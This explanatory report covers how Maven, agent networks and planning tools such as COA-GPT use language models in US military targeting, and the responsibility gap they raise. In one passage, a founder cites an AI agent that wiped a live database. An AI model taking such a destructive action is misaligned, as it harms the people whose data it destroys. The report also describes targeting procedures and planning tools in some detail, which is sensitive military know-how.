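# Foundation models and language-model agents in military planning and targeting, and who is responsible for the results

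## Targeting, military AI and the responsibility gap: the background

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to attack and how. Intelligence analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders have long done this work using databases, maps and meetings. Since 2023, armed forces have also adopted foundation models, which are large AI models, such as those behind commercial chatbots, trained on broad data and usable for many tasks without being built for each one. In a headquarters, they help search intelligence reports, rank possible targets and draft plans, and an officer approves or rejects the result.

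Philosophers and lawyers have argued for about two decades about a related case, autonomous weapons, which select their own targets once someone has activated them. Some hold that these weapons open a responsibility gap, in which no one is responsible for a harm that someone would have been responsible for had a human done the same thing. Others reply that someone is always responsible. Both sides mostly had in mind weapons that do one job within limits set before launch. Software that drafts options for a commander to choose from is a different kind of system, used at a different point in the process.

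### How a target gets chosen

The American targeting procedure is the best documented. The latest public edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides targeting into a cycle of six phases. The joint force commander is in charge of all the land, sea, air and other units in an operation, and component commanders lead the separate forces under this commander. The joint force commander's staff includes an intelligence directorate (J-2), an operations directorate (J-3), a plans directorate (J-5) and a military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, who advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement.

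In the first phase, the commander states what the operation is meant to achieve. Strategists, planners and intelligence analysts propose objectives and the measures the staff will later use to judge success, and the commander approves them. The commander also sets priorities among kinds of target, defines the criteria for identifying them, and decides who else, if anyone, may validate targets or approve the final list.

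In target development, the second phase, analysts establish what an object is and whether forces may lawfully attack it. They start from a whole system, for example an enemy's air defences or fuel industry, break it into components such as radar sites or refineries, and work down to single buildings and the parts of them worth hitting. Each candidate gets an electronic folder of intelligence, legal and planning material. In vetting, an optional check, intelligence agencies look again at whether analysts identified the object correctly. The agencies could not vet every candidate, so commanders request vetting when they see a high risk of a mistake or a possible civilian use. The Joint Chiefs state that a vetting reply does not restrict the commander's authority, and that its purpose is not "to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". In validation, a board or similar body then checks the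 candidates against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement.

Besides the target lists, the staff keep a no-strike list of protected objects, such as schools, hospitals and religious sites. Component commanders nominate validated targets, the air component normally merges the nominations into one ranked list, and the joint force commander approves it. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, the error behind the strike probably arose in target development.

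In the third phase, capabilities analysis, component staffs study each target's weak points, match weapons to them and reject pairings that cannot work, for instance because the target lies in a country where US forces have no authority to use lethal force. They also estimate effects, and trained and certified staff tell the commander how much collateral damage to expect. In the fourth phase, decision and force assignment, component commanders compare this analysis with the forces, sensors and weapons they have, and assign units. In the fifth phase, execution, the units receive their tasking orders, plan their missions in detail and carry them out. For targets that turn up too late for this process, forces use a compressed sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage), usually within the current 24 hours, with the same standard of diligence but often less information in the target folder. The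 sixth phase, assessment, is continuous in practice. Components report what their strikes achieved, and the staff use the reports to judge whether the operation is meeting its objectives.

The joint force commander acts personally at only a few points, chiefly in issuing guidance and approving the target list. Other people prepare nearly everything in between, as they did before AI was introduced. People easily forget this when they speak of "the commander's decision" as if one person looked at the evidence and decided in a single act.

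The Pentagon approved a revised edition of its military targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report that the new text allows AI systems to start certain steps under human supervision, whereas a human starts each step under the existing procedure. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own.

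### Weapons, recognisers and agents

A fire-and-forget missile is the standard example of a narrow weapon, meaning one whose users settle the kind of target, the area and the duration of use before launch. The crew picks an enemy vehicle and fires towards it. Late in the flight, the missile's seeker switches on and steers towards whatever in its field of view fits its programmed pattern. The crew can be sure that this will be the vehicle they chose only if nothing else in view fits the pattern at that moment. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a review of the debate over lethal autonomous weapon systems, quotes the Pentagon's statement that crews rely on procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker will meet only the targets an operator selected.

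A weapon with a narrow task can still choose its own targets. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that this arguably makes it autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

An object recogniser also has one task, but it does not fire weapons. Engineers train it on many images in which people have marked the tanks, launchers or aircraft. Given a new image, it draws boxes around the objects it detects, each with a label and usually a score for the strength of the match. An analyst then decides what the boxes mean. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which led to the Maven Smart System that US forces now use to manage targets, began with tools of this sort for sorting through video. A recogniser can mistake a bus for a missile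 launcher, and testers can count how often it does so on images whose contents they know. Its output does not show whether a correctly labelled truck belongs to a hospital.

A language-model agent is far less confined. It is built around a language model, a network that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue a text with likely next words, and that developers have trained further to follow instructions. Surrounding software supplies a goal, documents and a list of tools, such as a database search or a program that calculates flight times. The model writes a step. If the step requests a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text. This repeats until the draft is finished. Suppose an officer asks which of forty sites to strike first. The agent might look up each site, write out intermediate reasoning, drop a dozen and return a ranking with a paragraph justifying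 each entry. In Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain*, an official who asked for anonymity describes a simpler arrangement, in which staff give a generative AI system a list of possible targets and ask it to rank them based on the mission and the positions of aircraft, and humans review the answer.

Such a draft can go wrong in almost any way a staff paper can. It may contain a wrong date or a faulty inference, or leave out a crucial report. Estimating in advance how often these errors will occur is much harder than estimating how often a system will mislabel a bus.

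Under US policy, neither the recogniser nor the agent normally counts as a weapon. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the definition in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons. A weapon system is autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

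Both definitions require a weapon and an engagement. A recogniser that draws a box round a launcher does not engage a target, and neither does an agent that ranks launchers by importance. Both are decision-support systems, which give a human decision-maker information, rankings or recommendations but do not use force themselves. The Department of Defense directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions capable of automated target selection. On a plain reading, it does not cover planning software in a headquarters. Much decision support does not involve selecting targets. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines its use for resupplying artillery with ammunition and for shortening the 72-hour timeline for planning each day's air sorties.

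However, it is not always clear which systems the directive covers. In the older wording that Oimann quotes, a semi-autonomous weapon's functions may include identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators and prioritising the selected ones. The directive therefore applies to a program that ranks targets on board a missile launcher, because the program is part of a weapon, but it may not apply to one that produces the same ranking on a planner's computer. The company Scale AI already promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which agents plan and carry out actions in several steps. In July 2026, Just Security found it unclear whether the directive would cover this. By then, a White House memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

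The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. The political scientist Michael Horowitz writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that it does not require a human "in the loop" to approve each engagement, though officials often cite such a requirement. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, an article about US Central Command's war on Iran, reports a departmental policy that humans select all targets. Both accounts can be right if Defense One is describing how headquarters now work and Horowitz is describing what the directive requires of weapons.

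### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias first used the phrase "responsibility gap" of autonomous machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who are plainly surrendering, and suppose that nobody intended this or was careless. The argument goes by elimination:

1. Had a human pilot done this, the pilot would be responsible for a grave wrong.
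2. The programmers are not responsible. They built a system that learns and adapts, and they could neither dictate nor predict this particular choice.
3. The commander is not responsible. She ordered the aircraft into the area, but she did not order this attack, could not foresee it and had no control over it.
4. The machine is not responsible. It has no consciousness, and nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it.
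5. No one else has a better claim to be responsible than these.
6. Therefore no one is responsible.

Sparrow took this as a reason against using such weapons at all. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher 2017) quotes a passage in which he grants that we could insist on holding the officer responsible, but says this would sometimes mean holding people responsible for "actions over which they had no control". Deploying the weapons is then unfair either to the potential casualties or to the officer.

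Step 4 is the least problematic for present machines. Most critics dispute step 2 or step 3, usually by pointing to the people who chose to build or launch the weapon. Sparrow treated both steps as matters of degree: the more autonomous the weapon, the harder it is to hold its designers or the officer properly responsible. The argument does not apply to what Oimann calls easy cases, in which an engineer programs a weapon to hit civilians or an operator sends it on an unlawful attack. In those cases the weapon is a tool, and the person who misused it is to blame. A gap could exist only in hard cases, where no one had bad intentions or was careless, so whether there is one depends largely on how much care we expect of people who field unpredictable machines.

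Danaher takes two meanings of "autonomous" from the legal scholar Neha Jain. In the strong sense, a machine acts for reasons of its own. In the weaker, "emergent" sense, its behaviour depends on sensor data and probabilistic reasoning, which makes it adaptive and hard to foresee. Steps 2 and 3 depend only on the weaker sense, and a language model can be unpredictable in much the same way without having a will.

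Oimann also thinks some of the disagreement comes from confusing the responsibility gap with the problem of many hands. If forty people each contribute a little to a disastrous strike, it may be very hard to find out who did what or to divide the blame, but that does not mean nobody did wrong. The targeting cycle, with its boards and inherited folders, has this problem whether or not a computer is involved.

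### What "responsible" can mean

When a patient dies during an operation, the surgeon is answerable for it, meaning that the family may rightly ask her to explain what she did and why she thought the risk was worth taking, even if she made no mistake. They can fairly blame her only if she acted wrongly and had no adequate excuse. Legal liability is separate from both and depends on tests set by lawmakers and courts. For example, a hospital may have to pay damages for an employee's error even if its managers did nothing wrong.

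Criminal liability usually depends on the accused's state of mind. As Danaher explains, the accused must have intended the harm, known of it, or been reckless or negligent about it, depending on the offence. The Minab analysis in Just Security therefore separates the questions of whether a strike broke the law of war, whether it was a war crime, and whether any individual is criminally responsible. Finding that a strike broke the law of war does not settle the other two questions.

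Sparrow's discussion of punishment suggests that by "responsibility" he meant blame or liability. A reader could accept all six steps in that sense and still think that the commander owes the dead soldiers' families an account of why she sent the aircraft.

On most philosophical accounts, blame has two conditions. Under the control condition, people are responsible only for what was in a relevant sense under their control. A driver whose brakes fail without warning is not to blame for hitting a parked car, but she would be if she had ignored a warning light for a month, since she could have had the brakes repaired. Under the epistemic condition, people are responsible only if they knew, or should have known, what they were doing or risking. A host who serves walnut cake to a guest with an allergy has a good excuse if nobody told him about the allergy, but not if he never opened the guest's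 message about it.

In both examples the excuse fails because of something the person neglected earlier. Step 3 of Sparrow's argument relies on both conditions and can be challenged in a similar way. The commander could not steer the aircraft during the attack, but she decided to launch it and may have known that such aircraft sometimes go wrong.

In that case a human makes a choice and a machine then carries it out, well or badly. With decision support, the machine first produces a summary of the folder, a ranking or a set of plans. A commander picks from them, and people carry out her choice with ordinary weapons. There may still be a responsibility gap even though she knowingly made the decision, because the machine supplied part of what she believed about the target and some of the options she chose between. It is unclear whether an answer worked out for weapons that execute a choice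 also fits systems that shape it.

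## What general-purpose models do inside military targeting systems

How much a system shapes a commander's choice depends on which steps of the targeting chain it handles, from the commander's objectives to the assessment of a strike. The data company Palantir's Maven Smart System now has tools for most of these steps. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is one of the fullest public descriptions of the system. It draws on official demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

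Officials often call the platform simply Maven. Project Maven, the programme it grew out of, still exists and supplies some of the platform's data.

### From sensor to strike order

The process starts with data feeds. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had 179 data sources connected to Maven, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The feeds include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, also lists troop records and supply data. Maven puts all of it on one digital map. Analysts used to go from one system to another, and some compared printouts from terminals in different places.

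Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said in March 2026 that people once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If those figures were exact, software that did all the gathering would give them about 33 times as long for analysis, even if no AI model examined an image. The percentages are an offhand estimate by a man with a stake in the programme, but they suggest that a good part of Maven's speed comes from ordinary data engineering.

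Object recognisers then search the imagery, and their detections appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen. Forces collect far more pictures than people can look at. The chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites. But a recogniser is reliable only on scenes like those in its training images. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview about Manson's book, discusses the targeting cell that US European Command set up when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The cell's recognisers were not adapted to snow or to tanks. Staff gathered more satellite footage, called the technology companies for better algorithms and retrained the models overnight.

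An analyst then confirms or corrects the label, a check that CSIS describes as "quick and straightforward". It is much narrower than formal target validation because it does not establish whether forces may attack the object.

Once a user selects a target, Maven shows which aircraft and other weapons could strike it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, and a recommendation algorithm can propose and rank them. Whether a nearby jet low on fuel ranks above a distant one with full tanks depends on how much weight the designers gave each criterion. The user picks an option, orders the strike from the same screen and follows the result through surveillance feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this process had previously required "about eight or nine systems", with people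 moving detections between them by hand. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that in September he put the number at "six, eight, ten".

Maven also cross-references open sources with classified ones, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases, to identify potential targets before and during a war, according to Defense One. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, cited by Defense One, says intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, which planners then turn into a war plan. Even a system that recognises objects perfectly does not protect against an outdated entry in such a database if nobody looks at the site again.

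Maven could do nearly all of this before it had a language model. Defense One points out that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any such model. It concludes that Claude, the Anthropic model Maven used when the Iran war began, was an add-on the platform could work without.

### What language models add

Palantir connects language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. An officer can type a question in ordinary English, such as which air-defence units have moved since yesterday, and the model searches Maven's data for the answer.

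In these systems, the language model usually works on what other software has already detected. Palantir published an example in March 2026 in which an outside AI system detected objects, Maven took in the detections, and agents answered questions about them. Manson told an interviewer that in the Iran war the language models "aren't finding the targets through computer vision" but are speeding up the processes that lead to a decision. Any detection errors carry over into the model's output. If the detection software has labelled forty buses as launchers, a summary of launcher movements will include the buses.

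A language model can also add its own mistakes, because it interprets detections as well as retrieving them. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that language models can absorb thousands of detections and identify patterns across time. If the same three trucks left a warehouse before every missile launch, someone reviewing the detections day by day could easily miss the pattern, but a model given all of them might find it. The recogniser only labels the objects as trucks, while the language model's answer is about what the trucks are for. Batir said that the models also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. Analysts can't confirm a claim about intent by looking at the image, as they can with a label.

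Batir's last example was drafting courses of action, which are candidate plans stating which forces do what, where and when. Palantir had illustrated this in a 2023 demonstration video, in which an analyst asks an AI assistant about battlefield conditions, receives information and several proposed courses of action, and starts carrying out parts of the plan from the same window. The scenario was imaginary and the features were not yet available, so the video shows what the company intended but is not evidence that any army worked this way.

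Palantir's later documents, which CSIS reviewed, describe three tools for users who want to set up such work themselves. Maven Threads lets people upload and analyse documents. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets someone who cannot program build, test and release a function that relies on a language model. For example, a clerk might build one that extracts the unit, place and date from every new report.

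Headquarters staff can build and run many small agents in Maven, each with different instructions and data. Maven is therefore poorly suited to testing as a single system, because two officers who use it may be relying on quite different tools. A description of the product doesn't show how many agents staff have built or how many are involved in targeting. Some uses are purely administrative. For example, Maven's Machine-Assisted Disclosure feature, which includes a policy library backed by a language model, helps staff handle requests to share intelligence with allies.

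### Agents that do not wait for a question

In June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced a programme of AI agents that, unlike a chat assistant, work without waiting for a user's request. The agents "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Stanley's office leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Palantir supplies the underlying command-and-control software, and a smaller company, Lumbra, supplies software for coordinating the agents.

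The Department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The most natural reading is that no target is final until a human approves it. But because the system scans continuously and reports within seconds, the agents must do at least the first sorting of the day's thousands of changes to determine which deserve a commander's attention. The Department's statement would still be true if an agent noticed that a launcher had left its shelter and gave an officer three ways to destroy it, but passed over a second launcher that the officer then never heard about.

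The Department announced no test results but promised rigorous testing and oversight "throughout development and fielding", so some testing will happen while commands are already using the agents.

The most sceptical outside opinion in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* comes from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. In July 2025 he argued mathematically that current language models perform a limited number of operations for each token, or fragment of text, they produce, so they cannot avoid making things up on problems that require more. The argument is weaker against agents than against models that answer in one go, since an agent can use more tokens on a hard problem or pass the calculation to an ordinary program. It is still a reason to have a model use a flight-time calculator, when one is available,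 instead of estimating the time itself.

Illia Pashkov, who founded a company in the field, told Defense One that he had seen agents compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon. He also cited a firm whose agent wiped a live database. He worried about a confident agent running without a log or "a human who owns the call". A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme described great enthusiasm for letting people build their own agents, but admitted that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. Defense One reports that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

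### The figures for speed

The most widely quoted figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. An assessment of the 2023–2024 exercises found that the corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell with roughly 20 people, whereas the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". The two numbers may not be comparable, because the 20 are the members of a cell, while the 2,000 may include everyone who supported one. An exercise is also easier than a war in that the organisers know what is really at each location. Since the exercises began in 2023, before Maven had Claude, the result is mainly evidence about data fusion and object recognition.

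The only estimate of the speedup from language models alone comes from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who told Manson that they make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the figure without explaining how it was calculated, and it is unclear which part of targeting the official meant. If language models cut the time to draft a target folder from five hours to one, for example, a lawyer would still need as long as before to read it.

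In the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Stanley later credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). That is an average of about 340 a day, about a third of the opening rate. One would expect such a drop if staff had prepared many of the first day's targets in advance, although Manson notes that others were probably moving or newly found. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes the strike rate as "seemingly enabled" by AI.

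Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October 2026 that one person using AI can plan a single day's 1,000 strikes in four hours, a task that once took 50 people two weeks (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Assuming a 40-hour week, that is a reduction from 4,000 hours of work to four. Fox News' *America is 'humiliating' adversaries with advanced military tech* quotes him on another occasion comparing one person working for two weeks on Iran with 50 people working for six months on the second Gulf War. He may have meant different kinds of planning. Neither version defines the task, and Palantir sells the product.

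Carrying out 1,000 strikes in four hours allows a little over 14 seconds for each. Nobody could read a target folder in that time, so if the figure is right, people either read the folders at another stage of the process or don't read them at all. None of the published speed figures comes with an error rate. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence concerns speed and staffing.

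### From the 2023 demonstration to the models now in use

When Palantir published its demonstration in 2023, none of the leading AI companies had a model on the military's classified networks. A five-year contract in May 2024 extended Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or field, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks through its platform, which made Anthropic the first of the leading AI companies there. The Pentagon raised the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion in May 2025, and in July it renewed and expanded its own work with Anthropic.

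Claude was in Maven when the Iran war began on 28 February 2026. On 9 March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. Every combatant command was using it by then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. On 1 October 2026, the Marine Corps opened Maven accounts to all authorised personnel at every level of the commands its order covers.

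Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. This is close to Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months, which would give about 50,000 in January and 127,000 in September. Many of these users have nothing to do with strikes. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose chatbot service, is larger still, with more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). It serves unclassified work, so its user count doesn't show how many people use language models to prepare attacks.

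Claude's place in Maven was already in doubt when the war started. On 27 February, after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*, 2026). The agencies had six months to comply, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

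The Pentagon took slightly longer than six months to stop using Anthropic's tools. On 10 September, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether in early October, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

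Michael said that Maven users now have newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT, which they liked better than Claude, and xAI's Grok, which they found "way faster" than both. In October, Sankar gave a longer list for the Pentagon as a whole, with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models (those whose makers publish the trained parameters) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. As of late 2026, OpenAI and xAI models probably run in Maven, and Google's and Nvidia's may too.

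Sankar added that the users who build an application pick its model. Michael sensibly wants several models, because the best one may change from month to month and the Pentagon had depended on a single supplier. But this means an officer's agent, with the same instructions and data, may run on one company's model in June and another's in October. Tests of the June model do not reliably predict how the October model will rank a list of targets.

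### Other armed forces

CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's users but doesn't say which allies or what they use it for. An ally can also depend on such a system without operating it, as Ukraine did through a targeting cell in 2022. American staff used Maven to find Russian forces and passed the locations to the Ukrainians, who sometimes acted on them within seconds. According to Manson, the Americans called these locations "points of information", a term that fell just short of the legal definition of a target, but they still got into trouble over it. The cell used recognisers, and Claude did not reach classified networks until two years later.

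RUSI says that AI has become integral to modernising targeting in the armed forces of China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Because "AI" here covers everything from recognition software to chatbots, the statement is not evidence that any of the four uses a language model to rank targets or draft strike plans. RUSI also urges European governments to discuss how much they rely on American suppliers for sensitive systems.

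Israel's use of AI in Gaza comes up in nearly every discussion of the subject. Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser, says in a conversation with Manson that AI has allowed Israel to attack targets at a speed and scale "probably beyond what can be responsibly processed by its military". A Defense One article also describes the tendency to find targets faster than people can verify them as more prominent in the Israeli forces than in the American ones. Both sources describe too many targets for the time available to review them, a problem that a recogniser or a simple scoring program can cause as easily as a language model can.

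### Did language models choose targets in Iran?

Published accounts differ on what Claude does inside Maven. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that after Claude was merged with Maven in late 2024, commanders could generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Klare adds that the combined system could review damage reports after a strike and produce new lists within minutes. Defense One, relying on Joshi, reports that Claude did not directly recommend targets and mainly helped to synchronise Maven's other parts. Sankar told a television interviewer that people jump to the idea of "AI picking the targets" and said, "That's not what's happening".

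Part of the disagreement is about what "picking" means. An officer might ask a system for the 50 most important missile batteries in a database of 4,000 sites, read all 50 entries, strike out two and approve 48. On Sankar's description, she picked the targets because she approved each one, while on Klare's, the system generated and ranked the list. Both are right, but on either description the battery ranked fifty-first might have belonged in the top ten. Klare also attributes the lists to the "combined system", so his account is consistent with Claude translating the officer's request and an older program doing the ranking.

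Officials have confirmed some of this on the record. Stanley said in March 2026 that Maven identifies targets, works out courses of action and passes them on for action. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can decide faster. His spokesperson told Manson that the tools help generate "points of interest", a phrase similar to the careful wording of 2022. In these statements, none of them distinguished language models from the rest of Maven. The evidence that Claude in particular was used during the war comes from reporting by Manson and other journalists, and it is consistent with what CSIS and Michael say about the software.

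There is no comparable evidence for the further claim that a language model put particular sites on the target list in Iran. It is reasonable to infer that one did at some point, since the function existed, thousands of people had access, and an official had described staff asking a generative system to rank possible targets. But the number of such cases could be ten or ten thousand. The RUSI analysts consider it almost certain that AI-enabled tools played some part even in individual strikes that went wrong, but they find the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear. Manson, who spent years reporting on the programme, told Bateman that being assured a human always decides is "not sufficient" for judging what AI has changed. She wants to know how long the human had to decide, and whether officers who disagree with the machine first doubt the machine or themselves.

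## How language models draft courses of action, and how they perform in tests

Agents in Maven can draft courses of action, but public descriptions of the system include no measurements of the drafts' quality. Experimental planning tools and simulated crises provide better evidence. The US Army Research Laboratory has published the instructions, scoring rules and results for one of these tools, COA-GPT, in enough detail to follow a plan from the first prompt to the final score.

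### How COA-GPT drafts and tests a plan

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a tool built around OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo without retraining the model. The model's information about the mission comes only from its prompt. A planner enters the objective, a description of the terrain, and a list of all friendly and enemy units with the type and map coordinates of each. In one version, the planner also adds a satellite image with the forces marked on it. The software adds standing instructions to act as a commander's assistant and a few lines of military doctrine that name the main forms of attack and defence.

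In the test mission, 16 friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The model returned its plan in a fixed format, with a name, a summary of the strategy and one order for each friendly unit. The only orders available were to move to a point, fighting any enemy on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. Because the format is fixed, other software can read the plan, draw it as arrows on a map and run it in a simulator.

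After a human reviews the map and summary and types comments, the model rewrites the plan. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave every plan the same two comments. One was to attack the enemy's aviation with both friendly aviation units. The other was to send a scout alone to one bridge and split most of the remaining force into two groups to attack the enemy's artillery. Because these comments contain substantive tactical ideas, the human deserves part of the credit for any improvement that followed.

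Once the human approves a plan, the software plays it out several times in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. A plan earns 10 points for each unit that crosses a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and loses 10 for each friendly unit that is lost or retreats across a bridge. A plan that gets 12 units across, destroys 15 enemies and loses six units scores 210. The score includes no penalty for harming civilians. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for military language models, warns that the habit of judging such tools by enemy casualties or captured ground risks repeating the errors of past wars of attrition.

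The researchers generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. Even without human comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than all the earlier AI methods, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The version with images did about as well as the earlier methods. Human comments raised the scores and made them less variable. The best version still scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert, and COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did. The expert could redirect units throughout the battle, whereas COA-GPT's units kept their first order to the end.

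A current model would probably score higher in the same game, but the game would still be easier than war. The prompt contained the true position of every enemy unit, and most of the enemy force waited at the bridges for the attack.

COA-GPT is still experimental. In July 2026, researchers tried it with soldiers at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), leaders at several levels can now direct AI agents by drawing on a shared map, and researchers can swap in new components without rebuilding the system. The Army hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but it gave no performance figures. It also plans to study how generative AI changes the traditional responsibilities of planning staffs.

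### The military case for planning support

Supporters expect these tools to help staffs consider more options, work faster and make fewer mistakes. Much of the public evidence comes from DASH, a series of US Air Force experiments in 2025 that compared AI tools with human planners. Breaking Defense reports that in the first experiment, the tools doubled the number of problems people could handle and tripled the number of valid solutions, with error rates similar to human ones.

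In the second experiment, people and AI tools wrote detailed plans to strike a set of targets with particular aircraft and weapons. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). A general involved in the project said that some of the machine plans were not viable. Their errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people, which can be true even if some of its plans were not viable, because human plans fail too.

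Two companies in that experiment each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The Air Force also mentions an algorithm whose recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 90 of the 300 solutions to each problem would be invalid, or about nine even at 97 per cent, and someone would have to identify them.

The third experiment was held in autumn 2025 with American, Canadian and British personnel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best AI tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made. AI systems could generate plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes.

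This is the most impressive result in favour of AI planning, but the conditions suited the machines. The experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, described them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the participants under stress and gave people trained mainly in air operations unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant had only two years' training. The company behind the best tool had converted all the briefing data into a form its software could use. The result also compares the best of several tools with human planners in general.

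Some of these conditions are realistic, because people in wars are also tired and face unfamiliar problems. Participants often forgot or misremembered parts of a briefing of about 20 pages, while the best tools retained all of it. Software can therefore reasonably be expected to catch some human mistakes, such as assigning a missile to a target beyond its range. However, the published figures compare finished plans and do not show how many human errors a tool corrected. They are also little help in assessing the weather errors seen in the second experiment, because the simulation did not fully include weather and staff announced effects such as airfield closures by hand.

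Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's scheme, drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, so saving 18 minutes on it matters little if the other steps take hours. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The evidence supports using the outputs as first drafts for people who have time to correct them more strongly than it supports replacing those people.

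### How models behave in simulated crises

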